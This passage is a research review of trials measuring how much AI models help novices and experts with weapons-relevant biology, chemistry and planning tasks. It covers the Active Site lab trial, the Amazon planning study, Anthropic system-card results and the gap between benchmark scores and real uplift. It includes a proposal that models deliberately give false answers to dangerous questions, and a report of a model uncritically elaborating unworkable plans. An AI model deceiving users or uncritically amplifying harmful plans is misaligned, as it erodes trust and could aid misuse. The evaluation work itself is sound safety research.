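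Zhang and colleagues also propose that developers have models answer dangerous questions with plausible but wrong information, because users notice a refusal and look for a way around it. They didn't test this, and it might not work. Their participants tended to compare several models, so a false answer from one might stand out beside true answers from the others.

### Overconfidence with and without models

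The confidence ratings are more reliable, because participants entered them as numbers while they worked. Both groups were overconfident. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Above 40% confidence, participants with models were consistently right more often than the control group at the same level.

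Part of this overconfidence may come from the marking rule. A person who is rightly 90% sure of each of six statements has only a 53% chance of getting all six right, and few people would work that out before rating their confidence. But the rule doesn't fully explain the gap between 100% and 45%. A person with a 45% chance of getting all six right is only about 88% accurate on each statement, so being certain of them all is still overconfident.

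People with models were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. They may still have made more errors with full confidence, because their confidence ratings clustered between 90 and 100 while the control group's were more spread out. For example, if each group gave 100 answers, an assisted group that was certain of 60 and wrong on 55% of those would make 33 confident errors, while a control group that was certain of 30 and wrong on 65% of those would make about 20. The doctors who used the rare-disease model RaDaR similarly gave more right answers but were also more confident in their wrong ones.

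Overconfidence could also help explain the assistance gap. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. On most tests, assisted scores kept rising with time while control scores barely moved. Someone who felt certain after half an hour would have had little reason to ask a second model. The study doesn't show whether confident people stopped earlier or lost points by doing so.

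### Newer models on the same tests

The models in this study are now more than a year old, and model-alone scores have risen quickly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times each on eight biology benchmarks and found dramatic improvement. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% alone on VCT. SecureBio reports that a pre-release version of a newer model beat every other model it had tested.

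The Hindustan Times compares those newer scores with the novices' 28%. The difference of around 30 points isn't an assistance gap, because the novices used older models. Measuring the current gap would require testing a new group of novices with the newer models.

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that the best models already score near the maximum. Because these models make so few errors for people to catch, a new trial would probably find an assistance gap even among people who had become better at using models.

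## Novices with models in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested novices only on computer tasks. In a laboratory, a novice also has to find the right materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

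### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before learning which group they were in. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

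Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that used low-risk materials. Three core tasks together represented a demanding laboratory workflow. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

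Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The P value is 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4.2 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 |
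| Working with DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **−1.4** |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, where the interval was −1.8 to 28.1 points. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 62%). This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests and tested only for a benefit.

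The advantage in production partly reflects the earlier advantage in growing cells. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt production, and 53 people with models did so, compared with 42 without. Of those, about 26% with models and 21% without succeeded at production.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

There were only nine completions in total, and the group with models would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better.

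That rules out the effect the researchers had planned for. They had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a gain of 21.6 points. The result also rules out what most forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them.

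The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without a model and 40% with one. But they expected models to raise success by only about a third, while the superforecasters, at 8% and 16%, expected it to double. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed even without a model.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does little to show that the models made no difference.

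The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without them on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses data from tasks on which more people succeeded. This is a reasonable way to handle scarce data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it depends on models having roughly similar effects across tasks.

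Partial progress also favored the model group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached each step was larger in the model group for all but the last step of the DNA task. These leads are not independent, because participants must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to lead at later steps too. An analysis that accounts for this ordering gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

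### Why manual work has no model-alone score

OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial and wrote the METR post, says it was unclear how far such scores would carry over to novices working in a laboratory.

Subtracting the trial's 5.2% from o3's written score does not give an assistance gap. A language model can't do the physical tasks the participants did, so those tasks have no model-alone score. The two numbers also measure different things, since the written score is the share of questions answered correctly and the 5.2% is the share of people who completed several weeks of practical work. We could not predict the completion rate even from a perfect written score.

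Measuring uplift requires only the assisted and control scores. But without a model-alone score, nobody knows how well participants could have done if they had used the models perfectly. The low completion rate might mean that they made poor use of excellent advice, or that even the best advice available would have helped only a few more of them finish.

An experienced technician who followed a model's instructions exactly would give a rough substitute for the missing model-alone score. But the technician would have to resist correcting the model's mistakes, and would have manual skills that novices lack. An automated laboratory would not correct the mistakes, but its success would depend on the machines as well as the model.

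### Where the help was lost

Participants with models could fall short because they received wrong advice, didn't ask for advice they needed, didn't follow good advice, or lacked skills that text doesn't convey, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call such skills tacit knowledge.

Wrong advice is the explanation the records support most clearly. In the DNA task, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. This was also the only task where the model group had the lower success rate. Some of these errors may still be failures of elicitation, since better questions might have produced better answers, but the trial doesn't show how many.

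It is less clear how much participants lost by not asking. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models while the heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. About 40% appear never to have uploaded an image, even though a photograph could help a model work out what had gone wrong. (The true share may be lower, because the count left out Anthropic's Claude, whose logs did not include uploaded files.)

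Yet neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. The evidence is weak because the intervals are wide and struggling participants have more reason to ask for help.

The trial reports no direct evidence about advice that participants received but didn't follow. Finding it would require comparing each person's chat logs with what they then did at the bench. Righetti lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of logs as a problem that future trials still have to solve. One survey result bears indirectly on the question. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Users who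 lose trust may start to reject good advice, but they may also have learned, correctly, that some of the models' advice was bad.

Tacit skill is the usual explanation for results like these, but the trial only partly supports it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that participants needed to watch someone do the work. But the ratings compare YouTube with individual models, so they don't show that participants valued videos more than models as a whole.

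The pattern across tasks fits this explanation less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one, and it was the core task on which models seemed to help most. The DNA task, where models seemed to help least, required a lot of computer analysis before any work with samples. In this trial, incorrect technical details may have hindered the model group as much as a lack of manual skill did.

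A third group of novices, given written instructions that experts had checked, could separate these two explanations. If they still failed about as often as the other two groups, the obstacle would be skill. If far more of them succeeded, the obstacle would be the quality of the advice or novices' ability to get it.

### Smaller studies and the UK institute's findings

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

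These numbers are too small to show much. If the model had no effect, a first-attempt difference at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. The final laboratory analysis, a stricter measure, confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without.

The pilot was also much more forgiving than the Active Site trial. Experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which probably explains some of the high success rate among people without the model. The researchers concluded that the control group found the task too easy for the study to reveal much uplift. OpenAI provided model access and technical help.

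The observations are more informative than the scores. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its answers were so long that sorting through them slowed the work. Either problem can make a model with good biological knowledge a poor assistant at the bench, and a written benchmark would be unlikely to detect either one.

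The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing by the British government body, is consistent with the Active Site result, though it may at first seem to contradict it. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling physical samples. That is a claim about what is possible, and in the Active Site trial four people with models also succeeded, as did five people without them.

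Transformer also reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan with a model as with the internet alone. The study had a control group, but it assessed written plans, so the gain in actual laboratory work could still be small.

Other hands-on studies are scarce. Hong and colleagues cite the Los Alamos pilot and 2025 work by Anthropic and the UK institute as examples of research that was short or had ten or fewer participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. The results may conflict less than "mixed" suggests, because a true effect of around 1.4 times would fit both the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot, and neither was large enough to distinguish it from no effect.

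### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used a model from 2026. Even the Active Site participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of their study, because it arrived in August. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, and four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Developers released four new leading models during the trial.

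Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months and testing several models in each, because adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. He adds that a trial may understate what a model could do once its users have had more practice and other developers have built tools around it. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

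The trial also made the work easier than it would be outside, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. These conditions probably raised success rates in both groups, so the rates are weak evidence of how many people could do the whole job alone. They could have raised or lowered the measured uplift, depending on whether models are better or worse at helping with the parts that the trial left out.

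After forecasters had learned the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, only slightly more than the 5.2% in the original trial. They had greatly overestimated the first result and may have overcorrected.

Another trial of the same size would probably leave the same uncertainty if completion stayed that rare. Researchers would need roughly 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%. They could instead give participants more time, or make the main outcome how far people get through the tasks. With that outcome, a trial of 150 people could detect smaller effects than it could by counting only those who finish everything.

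## Trials of misuse planning with non-experts

In planning trials, novices play an attacker and write a plan for a dangerous task, which experts then grade. Participants don't carry out the plan, unlike in laboratory trials, where novices do real work on harmless tasks.

The first such trials found little benefit from language models. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64), according to a summary by Gupta and colleagues. With only 15 teams, the study could have detected only a large effect. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for the number of measures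 tested.

### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published a much larger trial in July 2026. It had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The trial used a model that its developer had not yet released.

In the first three fields, the researchers counted people as non-experts if they had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and allowed at most two courses on nuclear science. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other three because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice, and specialists because they might not need it. The first reason is questionable, because people with little or no biology training gained a great deal from models in Zhang and colleagues'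 study, though only on written tests.

Participants received a scenario with the weapon and target already chosen, and a profile of the attacker they were to imitate. There were three groups:

- One planned for six hours with a search engine, then revised the plan for four hours in a second session with the model.
- One planned for six hours with a search engine and then stopped.
- One had the model from the start and did not return for a second session.

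This design gives two estimates of uplift. "Generative" uplift compares plans people wrote with the model from the start to all the plans people wrote without it. "Revisionist" uplift compares one group's plans before and after the group revised them with the model. The second estimate is less reliable because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work.

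At least two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate graded each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated the chance that each stage and the whole plan would succeed. They judged every stage as if the earlier ones had worked. If two experts disagreed widely, the researchers brought in another.

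Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant on at least one measure, after correction for multiple tests, and equaled at least a tenth of the scale (1 point on the 11-point scale, or 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success). Both conditions had to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

The researchers also used three tests without a control group. In the first, experts judged whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and 10% of cases had to reach that level. The second was a keyword check for scientific or technical instruction from the model. At least 70% of cases had to contain it, and at least 96% did in every field. The third, a reliability test, compared the plans' estimated chance of success with the record of past plots. The table shows the expert ratings, the reliability results for delivering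 the weapon or nuclear material, and the finding on material uplift.

| Field | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Required chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

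The model met the standard for expert-level instruction in all four fields, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one. The results are compatible because the instruction rating describes what the model provided, while uplift also depends on how well people did without it. For example, if experts rated model-assisted plans 6.2 for accuracy on average and plans made with a search engine 5.6, the gain of 0.6 points would fall short of the required 1 point, even if the model had given expert-level instruction in two-thirds of cases.

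Participants may also misunderstand good instruction from the model or leave it out of their plans. Gupta and colleagues did not have the model write plans by itself, so their trial can't show how much participants lost in this way.

The rule was also strict. Chemical plans improved on operational measures when people revised them with the model, but the field did not meet the rule because technical scores showed no uplift. With about 45 people per group and a heavy correction for multiple tests, the trial could have missed moderate gains in any field. The finding of "no material uplift" in biology therefore does not show that the model gave no help.

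Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as slightly above the threshold, and the gain was clearest in the technical scores of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. The radiological plans passed the reliability test partly because their bar was low. Only 3 of 42 known radiological plots had led to the use of a weapon, compared with 214 of 387 chemical plots. Chemical plans would have passed the delivery part of the test if they had been held to the radiological bar.

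In response to the radiological finding, the developer added targeted training data and updated its content filters before release. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers repeated the tests.

### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Few developers ran such trials as of mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It listed "None" for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the list evidently omitted OpenAI's 2024 study, and it predates both companies' 2026 models.

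Anthropic describes its trial in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on how it tested the models. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic used unrounded scores to calculate ratios to the control average of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Opus 4 and control averages each have a margin of 13 points, so the ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as about 1.3 or as high as about 6 if both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions.

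Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 5 was impossible because it would have required a score of 125%. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out significant help for people with basic technical training. It released the model with stricter protections as a precaution, which was sensible given how imprecise the ratio was.

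Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an update to the earlier null result and points to how much models had improved since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference, but the Amazon study, with far more people, did not confirm biological uplift in 2026. Its strict rule can't fully explain why, since a gain of 38 points is far above the size it required. The models, grading and time allowed also differed. Assisted scores kept rising with time on most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, so six hours may have been too short for much of the benefit to appear.

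### Automated tests beside the human trial

The same system card gives scores for the models working alone, but on different tasks from the planning trial, so subtracting one set from the other wouldn't give an assistance gap. The model-alone scores can still show whether the automated tests rank models in the same order as the human trial.

| Model | Assisted score divided by control score | Model alone, long virology task | Model alone, questions answered better than experts |
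|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | – | 18 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 0.83 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 scored well above Sonnet 4 on the long virology task, and participants in the human trial also did much better with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 4. The 33 knowledge questions showed no difference between the two models. Three models are too few to say which kind of test predicts uplift better, and Anthropic considered the scores on the knowledge questions unreliable.

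Those questions still show how strong the assumptions behind a misuse proxy can be. Anthropic set the threshold by treating a well-prompted model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice", which amounts to assuming that the assistance gap is zero.

The 0.83 on the long virology task is also the best of five attempts. On a creative biology test, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average for that test because an attacker could not tell which answers were right, and the same reasoning applies to a best-of-five score.

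### When the model writes the plan itself

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares people using a model with the model alone on the same written task. The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no background in weapons or defence, so they would not count as novices in the other trials. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

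| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with software tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The six people in the internet-only group did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. The model alone averaged 0.3 fewer errors than the people using it, a difference far too small to mean much with five runs. The best human protocol had two critical errors, while the model's protocols had three to five.

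Anthropic ran the model alone to see whether an automated setup with more tools would close the gaps in elicitation and tool use it had seen in human trials. The near tie suggests that these biologists' errors came mostly from the model's limits. Novices using the model might fall further short of its performance alone, but nobody tested them on this task.

Neither the people nor the model averaged below 1.8 errors, Anthropic's threshold for a notable result. But on VCT, the virology test that Zhang and colleagues also used, Mythos Preview alone scored 0.57, while experts averaged 0.22. A model can therefore far outscore experts on short questions and still write a long protocol that would fail in several places.

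Anthropic gave the human evidence more weight when it judged whether the model could substantially help skilled teams create novel weapons. It concluded that the model could not, based on experts' interviews with the model and a second planning trial with ten biologists. Graders judged no plan in that trial to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports further planning trials but includes no plan written by the model alone. Anthropic gave the model to five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though a control group of three is very small.

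Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model helps skilled teams came from a harmless exercise on protecting crops. Two of three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three led by specialists, and the company suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, this result would still have occurred about one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

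*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside review, agrees with Anthropic that a later model is unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold, but objects that the decision rests on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, without an outside check. It also estimates that the people who set the human baseline in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model-alone score may be too low.

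### What experts can judge from a plan

In a planning trial, unlike a benchmark, participants decide what to ask, which suggestions to keep and when to stop checking, and a bad decision lowers the grade. In Anthropic's second trial with Mythos Preview, graders found cases where the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. A benchmark that supplies a sound question would not reveal this problem.

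The grades are uncertain. In the Amazon study, technical and operational experts rated the same model-assisted biological plans on their chance of causing mass casualties. The technical experts' average was 2.6%, and the operational experts' was 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure, which was below their 4% threshold, though the higher one would have been well above it. These ratings are more useful for comparing groups of plans than for estimating real danger.

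Fluent or thorough writing may also earn points that the content does not deserve. To limit this, Gupta and colleagues had facilitators remove phrases that revealed the use of a model, and told graders not to penalise brief notes that covered the necessary steps. But graders may still have recognised a model's style, and the paper reports no check on whether they could. Rubrics can reward detail in automated tests too. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps rather than to lower capability.

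Average scores also may not show whether any plan would work. Suppose a plan needs 20 correct steps, and people get 5 right without a model and 13 with one. The score with the model is 2.6 times as high, but both plans fail. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, but every participant's plan still contained a critical failure.

Participants' own impressions can differ even more from the experts' view. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from a later Anthropic exercise with two research scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear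 what score would have counted as crossing it.

Someone with an error-free plan would still have to carry it out. Anthropic notes that the procedure in its virology trial is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol, and in the Active Site trial most novices failed at much safer laboratory work with or without a model. But a real attacker could consult the model again after each failure, which participants who submit a plan only once cannot do.

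## Whether unassisted scores overstate or understate misuse uplift

People who assess a new model often have only its model-alone score and a control score from an earlier group of novices. The difference between the two is the model's lead. To turn that lead into uplift, they also need to know how much of it users lose:

$$\text{uplift} = (\text{model-alone score} - \text{control score}) - \text{assistance gap}$$

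This identity follows from the definitions and holds whenever all three scores come from the same tasks. An evaluator without an assisted score has to guess the assistance gap. The simplest guess is zero, which Anthropic in effect assumed for one of its 2025 tests.

### What happens when evaluators ignore the gap

In the 2024 diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and the control group scored 74%. Ignoring the assistance gap would have meant predicting an uplift of 18 points, but the trial found 2. The same calculation nearly matches the measured uplift on HPCT, the test of practical problems with human pathogens that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices. Models alone averaged 0.411 and the control group scored 0.104, which predicts an uplift of 0.307. The measured uplift was 0.309.

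The table adds three more results, all in percentage points.

| Test | Model's lead (the shortcut's estimate) | Measured uplift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US physicians, GPT-4 | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| Diagnosis, Pakistani physicians, GPT-4o | about 40 | 28.8 | +11.5 |
| Patient management, US physicians, GPT-4 | 8.0 | 7.3 | +0.7 |
| VCT, novices, compared with o3 | 38.7 | 22.6 | +16.1 |
| HPCT, novices, compared with the average model | 30.7 | 30.9 | −0.2 |

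An evaluator can't tell from the size of the lead how accurate the shortcut is. The shortcut overshoots by 16 points when the lead is 18 and when it is 39, but is nearly exact when the lead is 8 or 31.

The shortcut's success on HPCT is also partly luck. The novices' score has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so agreement to within 0.2 points is unlikely to happen again. The close match also depends on using the average model. A developer tests its own model, and if that model had scored 50%, the shortcut would have predicted about 40 points, though novices who used only that model might also have done better.

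The physician trials suggest a rough correction. Physicians with a model gained between 11% and 91% of the model's lead over unassisted physicians, so a 40-point lead could mean an uplift of 4 to 36 points. Members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing, so the range should start at zero or below. Even this very wide range doesn't allow for differences between the test and real misuse.

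These errors can spread when other people build on the estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to convert benchmark scores into the parameters of a risk model. It calls for benchmarks that are relevant to the risk and still distinguish between AI systems. A benchmark can meet both requirements and still overstate uplift by 16 points, because neither concerns users. The methodology also allows uplift studies as evidence, and an evaluator could use them to check the conversion.

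### The case that scores overstate uplift

Benchmark questions are better than the ones most novices would ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, yet people often take the scores to show how useful a model would be to novices. A test question might name the type of cell, what the cells are growing in and how they have changed, while a novice might write only that the cells "look weird" and upload nothing.

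The best objection is that this weakness may not last. One skilled user can write good prompts and share them, and developers can build chatbots that ask for missing details. It is also unclear how much poor questions worsen people's results. In the American physician trials, pasting in the whole case brought no clear benefit. Poor elicitation is a stronger reason to expect unassisted scores to overstate uplift when users must describe a situation themselves than when they can copy a written question.

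Users also reject right answers. Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen more often and lose users more points if models overtake people on more tasks. The loss probably will grow, because a better model gives users more right answers to reject. But rejection may not become more common, since people who keep seeing a model succeed could learn to trust it. Copying an answer takes no expertise, so this should be one of the easiest losses to fix. A redesigned chatbot cut physicians' assistance gap from 16 points to between 2 and 5 without a better underlying model. It is therefore risky for an evaluator to assume that today's users will always waste a large part of a model's ability.

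The need for physical work is the most convincing reason to expect unassisted scores to overstate misuse uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large gains from models in providing biological information and substantial gains in design. But it describes the gains across the whole process as low and uncertain, and says they do not rise steadily from one model to the next.

But manual difficulty also lowers the success rate of people without a model. Suppose 20% of people without a model and 45% of people with one get correct instructions, and one in five of those in each group can carry them out. Then 4% succeed without the model and 9% with it. Uplift has fallen from 25 percentage points to 5, but people with the model are still 2.25 times as likely to succeed. That ratio may matter more than the 5-point difference to someone who wants to know how many more people could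 do the work.

Completion rates can also hide gains in speed. In the Active Site laboratory trial, people with models grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average than people without them, and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no such difference across the full set of core tasks.

A novice might not have to do the manual work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study, considers a novice who designs a procedure with a model and leaves the work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Most of the barriers in the Active Site trial would disappear, and scores on digital tasks would become a better guide to misuse uplift. This is a serious objection, but there is little evidence about how such an arrangement would work. The novice would also have to get someone else to accept the job.

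The remaining argument is that models repeat much of what people can already find online. On the long virology task, people with web search and the key paper scored about as well as people who also had models. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues found that the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but they confirmed material uplift in only one.

This argument applies to evaluators who compare a model with experts or a fixed threshold and have no control group. Evaluators who subtract a control group's score have already accounted for what people can find online. Novices may also be unable to find or use information that is online. With ordinary web search, they got only 5% of the VCT questions right.

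### The case that scores understate uplift

A real user can try again. Evaluators often allow for this with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, someone succeeds at least once 23% of the time in five attempts and more than 99% of the time in a hundred. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* raises the question of which number better reflects the time and money an attacker has. Most developers' safety policies describe attackers too vaguely for a reader to tell.

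The formula overstates attackers' chances of success for two reasons. A model that misunderstands something may make the same mistake a hundred times, so the attempts are not independent. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is hard for a novice when the output is a written plan. Participants in the Active Site trial could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and only about one in twenty finished all three core tasks.

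People can also consult several models, while a developer usually tests one. If two models each get 60% of questions right and their errors are independent, at least one is right on 84%. A user who could always tell which one to believe would score 84%, but one who picked at random whenever they disagreed would still score 60%. In practice, models share some errors, and about half of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study were unsure which to believe. So access to several models helps people who can already judge answers, and it may do little for others.

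Human correction is a third source of extra performance, and it can add a lot. In the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, participants scored about 10 points above the model's best method. But that model made many mistakes, and the participants had time, practice and feedback. A novice in a dangerous field would know less, and newer models make fewer errors for the user to catch. Human correction is therefore the weakest argument that unassisted scores understate uplift when the user is a novice, but one of the better ones when the user is a trained scientist.

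Some tests understate what a model can do because they ask only once. Scale AI concludes from its study of novices that evaluators need interactive tasks instead of single questions. Evaluators can fix this problem by changing the test, without recruiting anyone. In the 2022 study, a more elaborate method raised the model's own score from 57% to 66% on the same exam. Evaluators who go further and count the best of many attempts can easily overstate what most users would achieve.

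Easy questions create a similar problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which they consider relevant to real risks. If a test has 95 easy questions and 5 hard ones, a new model that answers four of the hard questions instead of one raises the total from 96 to 99, which looks like almost no progress. Reporting the hard questions separately would help, although a score based on so few questions is very imprecise.

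Refusals can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, as they did on the long virology task. But refusals also stop some real users, so a test that removes them measures what the model knows and may overstate what the public can get from it. Evaluators can address both concerns by reporting scores with and without safeguards.

### Why the model-alone score is neither a ceiling nor a floor

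Users who know less than a model can still improve on its answers, so the model-alone score is not a ceiling on what they achieve with it, and uplift can exceed the model's lead over unaided users. On Humanity's Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 27.8% with models, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result rests on very few answers, but the 2022 study is stronger evidence.

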